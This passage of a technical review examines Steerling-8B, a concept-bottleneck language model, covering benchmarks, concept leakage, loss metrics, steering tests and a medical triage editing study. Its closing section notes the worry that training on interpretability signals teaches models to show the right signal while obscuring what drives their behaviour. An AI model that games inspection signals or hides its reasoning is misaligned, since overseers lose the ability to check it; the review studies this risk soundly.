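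Madsen and colleagues found that all four of their interpretability measures improved with more computation. The models detected concepts more accurately, kept the named and unlabelled parts more separate, relied less on the residual, and promoted words that better matched the concepts' names. This matters because a small gap in loss would be less valuable if larger models used their concepts less. The match between words and names improved mainly with more training text, while detection and separation improved mainly with more parameters, so no single way of dividing computation between the two is best for every measure. The trends are noisy, and Steerling-8B fell slightly short of two of the forecasts. For example, named and unlabelled concepts together supplied 88% of its predictions after mid-training, compared with a forecast of 92%.

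The sweep is fairly good evidence that concept training with a residual doesn't cause a rapidly growing loss of capability at small scales. The evidence that this holds for frontier models is much weaker.

### Steerling-8B against other models

Madsen and colleagues compared Steerling-8B with other open models on seven benchmarks before instruction tuning and on a partly different set of six afterwards. The fourth column leaves out the two mathematics benchmarks from the first seven.

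| Model | Training computation relative to Steerling-8B | Base model, seven tests | Base model, without maths | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 61.8 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 | 64.0 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 | 64.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 | 66.1 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 | 76.9 | 51.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 | 70.4 | – |
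| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 | 71.1 | 55.4 |

They report that the base model scores within about 10% of the others on average, which is about right, since its score is 11% below their mean of 57.8. After instruction tuning, its score is 26% below the mean of the five models in the table.

Steerling-8B's lead over LLaMA2 and DeepSeek comes entirely from the two maths tests. Without them, it has the lowest average in the table. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, it scored 44.4% and LLaMA2 scored 13.1%. The overall ranking therefore depends heavily on how much mathematics was in each model's training data.

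Of these models, LLaDA is the most similar to Steerling-8B, since it is also a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. Its base version scored about 10 points higher with roughly twice the computation, mostly because it did much better on MMLU and the two maths tests. Steerling-8B did better on two other tests, including ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions.

The scores also come from different evaluations, because Madsen and colleagues took the other models' results from published reports. OLMo 2 scores 79.8% on ARC-Challenge, while no other base model in the table exceeds 54%. This gap may partly reflect a different way of asking the questions.

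No results have been published for an 8-billion-parameter model trained in the same way but without concepts. The differences in the table therefore combine the effects of computation, training data, diffusion and concepts, and nobody can say how many points the model loses because of the concepts alone. Pretraining the missing model would take roughly another 161,000 processor-hours. Training two models with 1 or 2 billion parameters, one with concepts and one without, on several hundred billion tokens each would take much less computation and still be more informative than comparisons with LLaMA or OLMo.

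### Losses that came from masking and data

Some of Steerling-8B's weaknesses have clear causes outside the concept layer. Its MMLU score began to decline once about half the text was masked, and fell roughly a quarter from its peak. To test whether masking was responsible, Madsen and colleagues continued training from the final pretraining checkpoint for 10 billion tokens under two masking schedules. The MMLU score rose from 29.8% to 41.6% when the share of masked text varied evenly, but fell to 28.0% when it stayed around 80%. Scores on the other tests were similar under both schedules, except on GSM8K, where heavy masking did slightly better.

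The weak results in mathematics and programming had a different cause. Just over 100 billion of the 1.2 trillion pretraining tokens were mathematics or code. In another test with 10 billion tokens, a mixture with plenty of mathematics raised the GSM8K score from 14.0% to 44.1%, while training on code alone lowered it to 8.6%.

Madsen and colleagues applied what they had learned to the full mid-training stage. The average over seven tests, including two programming tests, rose from 32.1% to 42.4%, and every score improved. They also increased residual dropout and limited the number of concepts per token in this stage, so these stricter settings didn't prevent large gains. The settings may still have reduced capability, because better data and masking could have hidden a smaller loss.

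To isolate the effect of the short phases of steering practice in the concept training, the researchers ran the same 10-billion-token training with and without them and compared scores on five benchmarks. With steering practice, the model scored 1.4 points higher on MMLU and 1.6 points lower on GSM8K, and its other three scores differed by less than a point.

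## Checking that a concept means what its label says

A concept can be perfectly accurate and still carry information that its label leaves out. Suppose a sentiment classifier has a single concept, "mentions food", and reads a set of restaurant reviews that all mention food. Half of them are positive. The concept activation is 0.9 in the positive reviews and 0.8 in the negative ones, so with a threshold of 0.5 the model detects food correctly every time. If the final layer has a weight of 20 and a bias of −17, the logits for "positive" are

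positive reviews: 20 × 0.9 − 17 = 1

negative reviews: 20 × 0.8 − 17 = −1

The classifier gets the sentiment of every review right, although its only concept is whether the review mentions food.

Rounding both activations to 1 erases the difference between them, so every logit becomes 3, the classifier labels every review positive, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. The same error occurs if someone sees 0.8 for a review that plainly mentions food and corrects it to 1, which changes a correct "negative" to a wrong "positive".

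### Why training produces leakage

Joint training rewards this kind of leakage. Suppose the concept loss is a cross-entropy and all the activations start at 0.9, for an average concept loss of 0.105. Lowering the activation to 0.8 in the negative reviews raises that average to 0.164, but it lets the final layer cut the average task loss from 0.693 to 0.313. The concept loss would have to count more than 6 times as much as the task loss for this change to raise the total loss. Even that wouldn't prevent leakage for long, because a larger weight in the final layer would give the same task loss with activations of 0.90 and 0.89.

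The leak helps the model because the concept list contains nothing about sentiment. If the list had a concept such as "praises the restaurant", the model could get the same information from that concept instead.

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei and colleagues, 2021) and *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu and colleagues, 2021) drew attention to the problem. According to *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026), the two earlier papers found leakage in hard concepts, whose activations are either 0 or 1, as well as in graded ones.

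Rounding works in the food example because there is only one concept. With many concepts, the pattern of errors can leak information even after rounding. Suppose a model has 250 concepts that have nothing to do with sentiment, but it switches each one on in 52% of positive reviews and 48% of negative ones. If the concepts vary independently, counting the active ones identifies the sentiment about 74% of the time, even though the difference in any single concept is too small for most people to notice.

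Margeloiu and colleagues also found that independent training came closest to the intended behaviour, while joint and sequential training tended to put extra information about the input into the activations. The food example suggests why. In independent training, the final layer learns from the true labels, which are 1 for every review, so it can't learn to tell 0.9 from 0.8. In sequential training, the task loss doesn't push the concept layer to separate the two groups, but the final layer can learn to use any difference that happens to exist between their activations.

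Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that most affect an output. Under all three training regimes, including independent training, the maps suggested that concepts often didn't depend on meaningful features of the input. A concept can rely on a shortcut even if its activation leaks nothing. In the bird data that Koh and colleagues used, every crow has the same label for wing colour. A network can therefore predict black wings by recognising a crow, even if a branch hides the wings. A text model could similarly learn to detect "mentions food" from the word "restaurant".

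### Scores for leakage and entanglement

Debole and colleagues compared machine-written image labels with trusted ones and also measured leakage in the classifiers trained on them. Their leakage score takes only the least relevant concepts and compares how well the true labels for those concepts predict the answer with how well the model's activations do.

They rank the concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the answer, weakest first. They then train two linear classifiers to predict the answer from the first concept, then from the first two, and so on through the list. One classifier receives the true concept labels and the other receives the model's activations. At each step, the gap is the F1 score with activations minus the F1 score with true labels, and a negative gap counts as zero. The final score is

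LEAK = average gap / (1 − average F1 score with true labels)

Suppose there are three concepts. The true labels give F1 scores of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.90 as the list grows, and the activations give 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90. The gaps are 0.30, 0.25 and 0, which average 0.183. The true labels average 0.667, so LEAK is 0.183 / (1 − 0.667), or 0.55. A score of 0 means the activations never predicted the answer better than the true labels did.

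A model can also score 0 because its concepts are too inaccurate to predict anything, so the score is informative only alongside concept accuracy. The linear classifiers may miss information that more complex ones could extract. And the method needs true labels, which a corpus labelled entirely by machine doesn't have.

Concepts can also carry information about one another. In a model that describes faces, for example, the activation for "bangs" might depend partly on hair colour. To measure this, Debole and colleagues train a random forest, a combination of many decision trees, to predict the true concepts from the learned ones. They then calculate what share of each learned concept's predictive value goes to each true concept. If *P_j* is the share for true concept *j* and there are *k* concepts,

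disentanglement = 1 + sum over concepts of *P_j* log *P_j*

with logarithms to base *k*. With two concepts, an activation that is useful only for "bangs" scores 1. One with a 90% share for "bangs" and 10% for hair colour scores 0.53, and an even split scores 0. Some overlap is legitimate because real traits often occur together, so the same score for the true labels would be a useful comparison.

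Debole and colleagues found no strong correlation between concept accuracy and the other measures of concept quality on their three image datasets. High concept accuracy therefore doesn't rule out leakage. They also note that leakage isn't always harmful, since in some settings it has made models more robust when people intervene on them.

### Accurate models with meaningless concepts

Some recent image classifiers do well even when their concepts are nonsense. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) replaced sensible concepts with random strings such as "hboxpfschan" and, in another test, with terms from Roman law. On ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, models with a linear concept layer still classified more than 85% of images correctly.

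These models start from an image embedding *z*, which is a list of numbers from a pretrained network. One matrix, *W_c*, turns the embedding into concept activations, and another, *W_f*, turns the activations into class logits. Two linear steps in a row are equivalent to a single one:

logits = *W_f*(*W_c* *z*) = *W z*

Suppose the embedding has only two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and the answer depends on whether *x*₁ is positive. The concept layer computes

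"jurisprudence" = *x*₁ + *x*₂

"handle" = *x*₁ − *x*₂

Half the sum of the two activations is *x*₁, so the final layer can recover the answer exactly. This would still be true if the concepts were named "feathers" and "beak". With enough concepts, a model of this kind can match any linear classifier applied directly to the embedding, whatever the concepts are called.

The same algebra applies to text if a developer scores concepts by their similarity to a frozen text embedding and passes the scores straight to a linear classifier. CB-LLM avoids the exact collapse because it fine-tunes its encoder and sets negative activations to zero before the final layer, but this doesn't prove that its concept names matter. Training it on nonsense concepts would be an easy way to test whether they do.

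Tapli and colleagues address this by putting a nonlinear step inside the concept layer, so that the two matrices can no longer merge. They report that the choice of concepts then affects accuracy. This is a clear improvement, but their claim that it forces predictions to "genuinely pass through the concept space" is too strong, because the early concept bottlenecks also had nonlinear concept layers and still leaked information.

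### What the remedies achieve

Galliamov and colleagues compared graded and hard concepts under both joint and independent training. They also tested a penalty on how much information the activations carry about the input. The table gives accuracy on the bird photographs and on a set of animal photographs.

| Concepts and training | Birds | Birds, with penalty | Animals | Animals, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
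| Graded, joint | 70.8% | 72.6% | 87.6% | 87.4% |
| Graded, independent | 63.9% | 64.6% | 85.2% | 85.3% |
| Hard, joint | 65.0% | 65.5% | 85.3% | 85.6% |
| Hard, independent | 64.4% | 69.1% | 83.6% | 83.4% |

Without the penalty, making concepts hard lowers the accuracy of joint training by 5.8 percentage points on the birds and 2.3 on the animals. With graded concepts, independent training lowers accuracy by 6.9 and 2.4 points. Both remedies remove legitimate sources of accuracy as well as leakage, so these losses don't measure how much accuracy came from leakage. A hard concept can't represent uncertainty about a blurred wing, and independent training doesn't let the final layer adapt to the concept layer's mistakes. Using both remedies together lowers accuracy only slightly more than using one.

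The penalty builds on the information bottleneck, a principle for keeping only the information that a task needs. In one version, the loss is

total loss = task loss + concept loss + β × I(input; concept activations)

where I is the mutual information and β sets the strength of the penalty. Galliamov and colleagues tested two versions on seven models. All 14 combinations improved accuracy on the birds, but on the animals only six improved, seven got worse and one didn't change. The statement in their abstract that the penalised models "consistently outperform" the originals is therefore wrong for the animals. On a third dataset, of assorted objects and animals, graded concepts with joint training improved from 79.7% to 86.0%, almost matching the 86.6% of a standard network.

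They also report much less leakage and more predictable interventions. However, the penalty may not target the most harmful leakage. In the food example, the leaked sentiment is one bit per review, and it lowers the task loss. A penalty that treats all information alike would first remove details that lower neither loss, such as the length of the review, and might leave the leaked bit in place.

Choosing better concepts reduces the incentive for leakage. Tapli and colleagues propose a way to compare concept lists before training. They use a model that embeds images and text to score how similar each image is to each concept, then normalise the scores and convert them into probabilities with softmax. If a few concepts stand out, the entropy of these probabilities is low. With four concepts, probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.94, compared with 1.39 if all four are equal.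 In a second version, they first average the scores over the images in each class, which favours concepts that help identify the class.

Low entropy is a sensible first filter because it shows that a list is selective for these images, but the concepts may still be incorrect, since the embedding model could match an image strongly to the wrong one. The highest possible entropy also grows with the number of concepts, so entropies are directly comparable only between lists of the same length.

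All these measurements of leakage and its remedies come from image tasks. The papers discussed so far offer less direct evidence on text. Elazar and Goldberg recovered authors' race from a network they had trained to remove it, but that network had no named concepts. CB-LLM's corrected labels contain class information by design, so its concepts can leak even if they fit the labels perfectly. In 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Steerling-8B, more teacher forcing produced concepts whose words matched their names much better. This agrees with the case for independent training, although a match between words and names does not measure leakage.

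### Steerling-8B's concept loss

Madsen and colleagues distinguish two requirements for a good explanation. It should correctly predict what happens when someone edits a concept, and the concept's description should be true. The architecture meets the first requirement at the output layer, but the second depends on training and needs evidence. Three of their four measures are relevant to the second, at least indirectly. The fourth is the share of a prediction that comes from concepts, which is unrelated to what the concepts mean.

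| Measure | After pretraining | After mid-training | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Match between names and words, out of 5 | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 1.91 | 1.55 | 2.86 |

A concept loss of 0.002 looks excellent, but a predictor that ignores the text would do almost as well. The following comparison is a separate calculation and doesn't appear in their paper. Suppose an average chunk has ten labels out of 33,732. The predictor gives every concept the same probability, *p* = 10 / 33,732, or about 0.0003, in every chunk. Its average loss is

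−*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*) ≈ 0.0027

Ten labels per chunk is probably slightly too many. The annotator that labelled the corpus made 4.93 million predictions for about 597,000 held-out chunks, or 8.3 per chunk. At that rate the predictor scores 0.0023, which rounds to 0.002.

A predictor that ignores the text but uses the frequency of each concept would do better still. If a tenth of the concepts accounted for 90% of the labels, for example, its loss would be about 0.0019. A detector that found half of the 8.3 labels with 90% confidence, raised no false alarms and used only the average frequency for the rest would have a loss of about 0.0012. The losses of a useful detector and a useless one therefore differ by only about 0.001, which is one unit in the last digit of the published figure. A loss that rounds to 0.002 can be anywhere between 0.0015 and 0.0025, and that range includes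 both predictors that ignore the text as well as a detector that finds a small share of the labels.

For the same reason, the forecast of Steerling-8B's concept loss is less impressive than it sounds. Madsen and colleagues write that the forecast from smaller models was accurate to within 0.0004, but 0.0004 is about a fifth of the loss.

Steerling-8B may still detect concepts. In the smaller models, the concept loss fell as the models grew, which would be surprising if they had learned only how common each concept is. But the published figure is weak evidence of detection. It would be much more informative to report how much the model improves on a frequency-only predictor, separately for common and rare concepts.

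### Do the words match the name?

The second measure, known-concept alignment, tests whether a concept promotes suitable words. For each concept in a random sample, Madsen and colleagues list the tokens whose logits its embedding raises most. A language model then rates how well the list matches the concept's name and description. A rating of 3 means that some tokens fit but many are off-topic, and 4 means that most fit. The average after mid-training is 3.77, which is fairly good.

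Mistral-Small-3.1 both named the concepts and acted as the judge, so it could approve words that fit its own misunderstanding of a term. The human study of concept names makes this less worrying, but its participants rated words from the training text, not the words that Steerling-8B promotes.

An average can also hide failures. With an average of 3.77, as many as about 31% of the concepts could have a rating of 1 if the rest were rated 5. It would help to know the share of concepts rated 1 or 2, and how the judge rates the same words when paired with another concept's name. An average of 3.77 would mean much less if mismatched pairs averaged 3 than if they averaged 1.2.

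More importantly, alignment tests only a concept's embedding, not the separate detector that determines when the concept is active. A "tax law" concept could promote "deduction", "IRS" and "filing" and get a perfect rating even if its detector responded to every text about money.

Madsen and colleagues say that no training objective directly rewards alignment, which would make it a more independent test. This is true of pretraining, but the steering practice in mid-training rewarded the model for producing a concept's characteristic words after the software had added that concept to the hidden state. Alignment after mid-training therefore partly measures how well this practice worked, though it rose by only 0.04.

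### How the named and unlabelled parts mixed

A low independence loss would suggest that *U*, the part of the hidden state for unlabelled concepts, doesn't duplicate *K*, the part for named concepts, but it wouldn't show that the named concepts have the right names.

For the first two-thirds of pretraining, this loss stayed close to zero. It then rose sharply and peaked at about 2.7. Madsen and colleagues attribute the rise to two training schedules. By then the software was masking most of the text, which left the model with little context. It was also substituting the true labels and the ideal unlabelled part less often than before. The output layer therefore depended more on the model's own concept predictions just as those predictions became harder to make. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is the timing. Both schedules changed over the same period, and no experiment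 separates their effects. The problem had not appeared in earlier tests on smaller models.

Mid-training reduced the loss by 19%, from 1.91 to 1.55. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to a revised penalty, although they also changed the masking, the teacher forcing and the number of active concepts at the same time. After instruction tuning the loss was 2.86, the highest of the three figures. They write that it "does decrease", presumably by mistake, since the same sentence interprets the change as more overlap between known and unknown concepts. They suggest that concepts are harder to predict here because those in an assistant's answer may differ from those in the user's message, whereas neighbouring chunks of a web page usually have similar concepts.

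It is hard to judge how serious these changes are because the loss has no fixed scale. According to its formula, doubling every number in *K* quadruples the loss without changing the correlation between *K* and *U*. If the two parts are correlated, the loss also grows roughly in proportion to the number of masked positions in a batch. Heavier masking could therefore raise the loss without any increase in overlap, if the software also masked the evaluation batches more heavily.

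Results from the smaller models confirm how sensitive the loss is. A final training phase that ended teacher forcing and limited the number of active concepts reduced the loss by a factor of 3 to 10, while the other measures barely changed. The two forecasts for Steerling-8B were also far apart, at 2.16 and 0.62. A correlation that always lies between 0 and 1 would make the stages of training easier to compare.

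### What a linear test misses

The independence loss uses covariance, so it detects only linear relationships. Suppose a concept activation is 0, 0.5 or 1 equally often, and an unlabelled unit is 1 when the activation is 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Anyone who knows the activation can work out the unit's value exactly. But the covariance is

average of the product − product of the averages = 1/6 − (1/2 × 1/3) = 0

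The unlabelled unit records whether the concept is borderline, but a linear test finds no relationship between the unit and the concept. A second classifier that used both would get more information about the text than the concept's label implies.

Opposite relationships in different types of text can also cancel out. If an unlabelled unit rises with "formal tone" in web pages and falls by the same amount with "formal tone" in code, their covariance over a balanced mixture can be zero. Testing each type of text separately would detect both relationships, even with a linear measure.

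Zero covariance may be enough for dividing up the credit for a prediction, but the unlabelled part can still contain information about the concept.

### A test procedure

The order of the tests matters because a concept that fails an early test can give misleading results on later ones. For example, a concept that the model doesn't detect will pass a test for leakage, because it has no information to leak.

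1. Experts label a sample of passages for each concept that people will rely on, without seeing the model's activations. The sample should include near misses, such as a review that calls a film "food for thought". If the experts often disagree with one another, the concept needs a clearer definition before anyone tests the model.

2. The developer compares the model's detections with the expert labels, and with two simple baselines: a predictor that knows only how common the concept is, and a keyword search. For rare concepts, the results should include precision. If a concept occurs in one chunk in 10,000 and the detector wrongly flags 1% of the others, there are about 100 false alarms for every real case, although the area under the ROC curve can still be 0.99.

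3. Editors change the passages in pairs. In one version they remove the food from a review and keep the sentiment, and in the other they reverse the sentiment and keep the food. The activation for "mentions food" should fall in the first version and barely move in the second. This is the most direct check for shortcuts.

4. The developer trains a small version of the model on irrelevant concepts, or on real concepts with their labels shuffled between texts. If its accuracy hardly drops, the original model's accuracy is no evidence that its concepts are meaningful.

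5. To test for leakage, the developer takes passages with the same expert label for a concept and trains a new classifier to predict something unrelated from the activation alone. In the food example, it would predict sentiment with 100% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Positive reviews may really say more about food, so the experts should also grade how strongly each passage expresses the concept, and the comparison should use passages with equal grades. A second run with all the activations together can reveal leakage that is spread over many concepts.

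6. If the model has a side channel, the developer trains a new nonlinear classifier to predict each concept's expert labels from it, separately for each type of text. High accuracy means that the side channel duplicates the concept.

7. The developer repeats the tests after every later stage of training, on the kind of text that the model will handle in use. Steerling-8B's independence loss nearly doubled during instruction tuning, so results from the base model may not hold for a chatbot built on it.

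## Checking that the model uses its concepts and responds to edits

A concept can match its label perfectly and still have no effect on what a model writes. To check whether the named concepts matter, developers can measure how much of a prediction comes through them, edit one and see whether the output changes as expected, or test whether people make better decisions with them. A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, it might write about tax law whenever someone increases the strength of its "tax law" concept, yet rely on other parts of its hidden state when it predicts ordinary tax documents.

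### How much of a prediction comes through the concepts

Madsen and colleagues use a score called concept contribution, the share of a prediction that comes from concepts instead of the residual. For Steerling-8B, it rose from 0.62 early in pretraining to 0.876 after mid-training. The score counts named and unlabelled concepts together, so a model that used no named concepts could score just as high. Most of the early 84% figure in Guide Labs' release announcement could therefore come from unlabelled concepts, which bypass the named ones. Guide Labs overlooks this when it takes the figure as a sign that editing concepts changes "what the model does rather than nudging a side channel".

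A better score would count only the named concepts. Morishige's low figures come from one sentence, but anyone could calculate the named concepts' share over a large sample of text using Guide Labs' notebook, which splits each logit into the three parts.

Even the named share can mislead, because what matters for the choice of a word is its lead over the alternatives. Suppose "case" and "charges" get these made-up contributions:

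| Token | Named concepts | Unlabelled concepts | Residual | Logit | Concept contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "case" | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 3.7 | 89% |
| "charges" | 2.0 | 0.9 | −0.4 | 2.5 | 88% |
| Difference | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.2 | – |

Both words score nearly 90%, but the residual supplies two-thirds of the amount by which the logit for "case" exceeds the logit for "charges". The named concepts supply more than half of each logit but only a twelfth of this difference.

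A more direct test of how much the model needs its named concepts is to replace all their activations with their averages over other texts and measure how much worse the model predicts. Guide Labs removed the residual at test time in a similar test and found little effect on several benchmarks.

Accurate concept detection doesn't show that the model uses the concepts either. Guide Labs reports an area under the ROC curve of 0.962 for known concepts in held-out text, which is much better evidence of detection than the concept loss of 0.002. In the earlier design, Ismail and colleagues also found that probes detected concepts more accurately from the concept part of the hidden state than from the rest.

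### Steering by adding a direction

The simplest edit replaces an activation in the concept layer. As long as the residual stays fixed, the edit's effect on each logit at that step can be calculated with arithmetic. Ismail and colleagues contrasted this kind of edit with prompting and described it as "directly editing the internal variables that determine the output".

The steering that Madsen and colleagues tested works differently. It adds the concept's embedding to the hidden state before the concept layer, at every masked position and in every transformer layer from a chosen one onwards:

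new *h* = *h* + γ*e*

Here *e* is the concept embedding scaled to length 1, and γ is the strength. Each concept has its own γ, chosen so that the largest direct effect on any token's logit is the same for every concept. If one unit of *e* raises the logit of its most affected token by 0.5 and the target increase is 5, γ is 10.

The later layers transform whatever steering adds, so no simple formula predicts the final logits. The concept layer's exact arithmetic therefore doesn't apply to the edits that the steering benchmark tests.

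Steered text also doesn't prove that the concept layer contributed. The named, unlabelled and residual parts always add up to the original hidden state, so a direction that is still present at the last layer reaches the output through the residual even if the detector doesn't respond to it. For example, steering could fill a text with landlords and leases while the activation for landlord-tenant law stays at zero.

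Turning a concept down by subtracting its effect from the logits lowers the logits of words it promotes but raises those of words it discourages. When Madsen and colleagues did this for academic and commercial publishing, unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. They therefore lower only the logits of the promoted words, and they also subtract the concept's direction from the hidden state. This should keep the model from writing the concept's typical words, but a model can act on a concept without using those words.

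### The steering benchmark

Madsen and colleagues tested steering on 72 randomly chosen concepts. The model continued a fixed prompt for 128 tokens, and a language model scored the text from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept and from 0 to 2 for fluency and coherence. They combined the two averages with the harmonic mean:

score = 2 / (1/concept + 1/quality)

This is low if either average is low. The comparison method puts the concept's name and description in the prompt without changing the hidden state. The table includes later results from mid-training.

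| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Pretrained, concept in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Pretrained, steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After 10 billion more tokens, steered | 1.208 | 0.989 | 1.088 |
| The same, with steering practice | 1.244 | 1.139 | 1.189 |
| After full mid-training, steered | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

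After pretraining, steering expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt but produced much worse text, so the prompt did better overall. Part of the prompt's advantage may have nothing to do with concepts. The prompt raised quality well above that of unsteered text, probably because a name and a description give the model something coherent to write about. A fairer comparison would steer the model from a prompt of similar length on a neutral subject.

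More seriously, about a third of the concepts, the less frequent ones, never activated, however strongly the researchers steered. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to pretraining, which never added concept embeddings to the model's hidden states. This is plausible because the detector and the embeddings are separate weights, and nothing in pretraining required a detector to respond to its own concept's embedding.

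*Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) had already reported a test on 100 concepts with 20 prompts each. Steering raised the concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered quality from 1.633 to 1.371. Nguyen describes both scores as high, but if the scale is again 0 to 2, 0.783 is well below the midpoint. The post also demonstrates suppression on a question about a landlord who won't return a deposit, but it reports measurements only for turning concepts up and doesn't compare steering with prompting.

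### Teaching the model to respond

Madsen and colleagues then trained the model on the edit itself. Labels on individual tokens let the software add a concept's embedding exactly where the text expressed that concept. Two new losses applied at those positions:

respond loss = average of −log *a*

express loss = average of −log(total probability of the concept's characteristic words)

Here *a* is the activation of the added concept. If adding "tax law" produces an activation of only 0.1, the respond loss is 2.30, and at 0.9 it falls to 0.11. The express loss penalises concepts that activate but don't change the text. If "deduction", "IRS" and the other characteristic words have a combined probability of 0.2, the express loss is 1.61. Like Zhang and colleagues' synonym loss, it doesn't depend on how the probability is divided among the words, so a model could reduce it by raising the probability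 of just one word everywhere.

The ordinary token loss stayed on to keep the text coherent, but the concept, reconstruction and independence losses were off. Each of the four phases of this practice lasted only 90 steps.

Adding the practice to the 10-billion-token run raised the harmonic mean from 1.088 to 1.189, mostly by improving the quality of the text. It hardly changed how strongly the text expressed the concepts. Most of the improvement in concept expression came from the further training alone, which raised the concept score from 1.072 to 1.208.

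The full mid-training run scored 1.148, lower than the short run with practice. The two runs used different data, and the full run continued for many billions of tokens after the last practice phase, so some of the effect may have faded. Madsen and colleagues write that the target concept now activates in a single step, but they don't say how many of the previously failing concepts now work.

Steering's final score of 1.148 is almost equal to the prompt's 1.156, but the prompt was scored on the model before mid-training. Mid-training improved the model's general abilities, so the model may also respond better to prompts now. It is therefore unknown whether steering now does as well as a plain prompt.

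Averaging the scores before combining them also inflates the result. If half the texts scored 2 for concept and 0 for quality, and the other half scored 0 and 2, both averages would be 1 and so would their harmonic mean, even though every text had failed. When Madsen and colleagues calculated the harmonic mean for each text first, the average was 0.843 after pretraining and 0.963 after mid-training.

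### Understanding or a learned control

If a model was trained on an edit, responding correctly to that edit is weak evidence that it understands the concept. A detector can satisfy the respond loss by measuring how much of its own concept's embedding is in the hidden state, which requires no knowledge of tax or landlords. The express loss then links the embedding to a list of words. Together, the two losses could teach the model only to use those words more or less often when the concept is edited.

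A control that works only because the model was trained to respond to it may be all that a developer needs. But the response to an edit shows what happens when someone steers the model, and doesn't show that the concept influences what it writes without steering.

The results without practice are better evidence that the embeddings carry meaning, because the model had not been trained to respond to added embeddings. Steering still raised the concept score from 0.033 to 1.072. This increase may partly reflect vocabulary, since most concept embeddings directly promote words that match their names.

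Leaving some concepts out of the practice and testing them afterwards would help to separate the two explanations. So would testing for effects that a word list can't produce. For instance, if someone steers the model towards landlord-tenant law and asks what "the deposit" refers to in an ambiguous sentence, a model that understands the concept should choose money held against damage over money paid into a bank.

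How well steering works also varies between concepts in ordinary language models. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) describes 1.4 million steered texts covering 150 concepts. A classifier that used the model's hidden states from the first few steps of generation predicted whether steering would work on new concepts with a macro-F1 of about 0.7. An average over concepts is therefore a poor guide to any one of them, and developers should test each concept they intend to rely on.

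They should also look for side effects that the quality score would miss. A fluent but wrong answer would score well on Steerling-8B's benchmark as long as it expressed the right concept. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) gives the example of steering a model to trust a supplied document over its own knowledge. The test covers whether the model keeps its general abilities, whether it can still answer from its own knowledge when there is no document, and whether it becomes easier to mislead with a distracting one.

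### An independent test in medical triage

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether editing Steerling-8B's concepts could correct dangerous mistakes. They gave the base model 400 patient cases labelled by doctors, 144 of which contained a hazard such as a drug interaction or an obstetric emergency. They counted a response as detecting the hazard if it contained a phrase from a fixed list, such as "call 911".

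For each case, they picked the 20 concepts whose activations differed most between the hazards the model had caught and those it had missed, and replaced these activations in the concept layer with fixed values. The table covers the 132 hazards in cases written by a doctor. The unedited model caught 47 of these and missed 85.

| Edit | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
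| 20 selected concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| 20 selected concepts set to a high but normal value | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
| 20 random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |

The edits did more harm than good, and editing the selected concepts was no better than editing random ones (*p* = 0.84). Basu and colleagues conclude that the concepts contribute negligibly to the model's computation, noting that 99.92% of the activations were below 0.01.

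That sparsity is normal for this design. Steerling-8B has 33,732 named concepts, so 0.08% is about 27 per case. A typical passage in its training data has about eight labels, so a perfect detector would leave an even larger share of concepts near zero.

A bigger problem with the experiment is that setting 20 random concepts to zero changed the verdict on 55 of the 132 hazards. The average activation was about 0.0001, so these edits usually removed almost nothing. The verdicts probably changed because the model's responses vary from run to run. Basu and colleagues mention switching off random sampling, which causes such variation, only for experiments on another model. Rerunning Steerling-8B without edits would have shown how many verdicts change by chance.

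The model also barely distinguished hazards from harmless cases, flagging 35% of the hazards and 30% of the harmless cases. Basu and colleagues describe all its concepts as medical, but only about 8% of the Atlas concepts are, so the model may have no concept close to "needs urgent care".

The study is still evidence that a concept layer doesn't necessarily make errors easy to correct. The selected concepts had nearly the same average activation in caught and missed hazards (0.053 and 0.051), so looking at them would not have helped a doctor spot the mistakes. However, the study doesn't test the steering practice, which trained the model to respond to embeddings added in earlier layers rather than to new values in the concept layer.

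Basu and colleagues also tested an ordinary model, Qwen 2.5 7B. A linear probe on its hidden states separated hazards from harmless cases almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.98. However, the model's responses flagged only 45% of the hazards, or 73% with a better list of phrases. Adding a direction found after training corrected 19 of 79 missed hazards and lost 4 of 65 correct detections. The researchers computed this direction from the same cases they tested it on, which may partly explain why the result looks much better than Steerling-8B's. Clamping the features of a sparse autoencoder changed no verdicts.

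### Training on the signal that people inspect

A common worry in AI safety is that training on an interpretability signal makes the signal unreliable, because the model may learn to produce the right signal without changing how it makes decisions. In *simulus shortform*, the LessWrong user simulus calls Steerling-8B an obvious example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for this kind of training.

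Research on models that write out their reasoning supports this worry. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) cites three 2025 papers on the risk that training against the written reasoning, or on the final output alone, teaches a model to obscure information that affects its behaviour.

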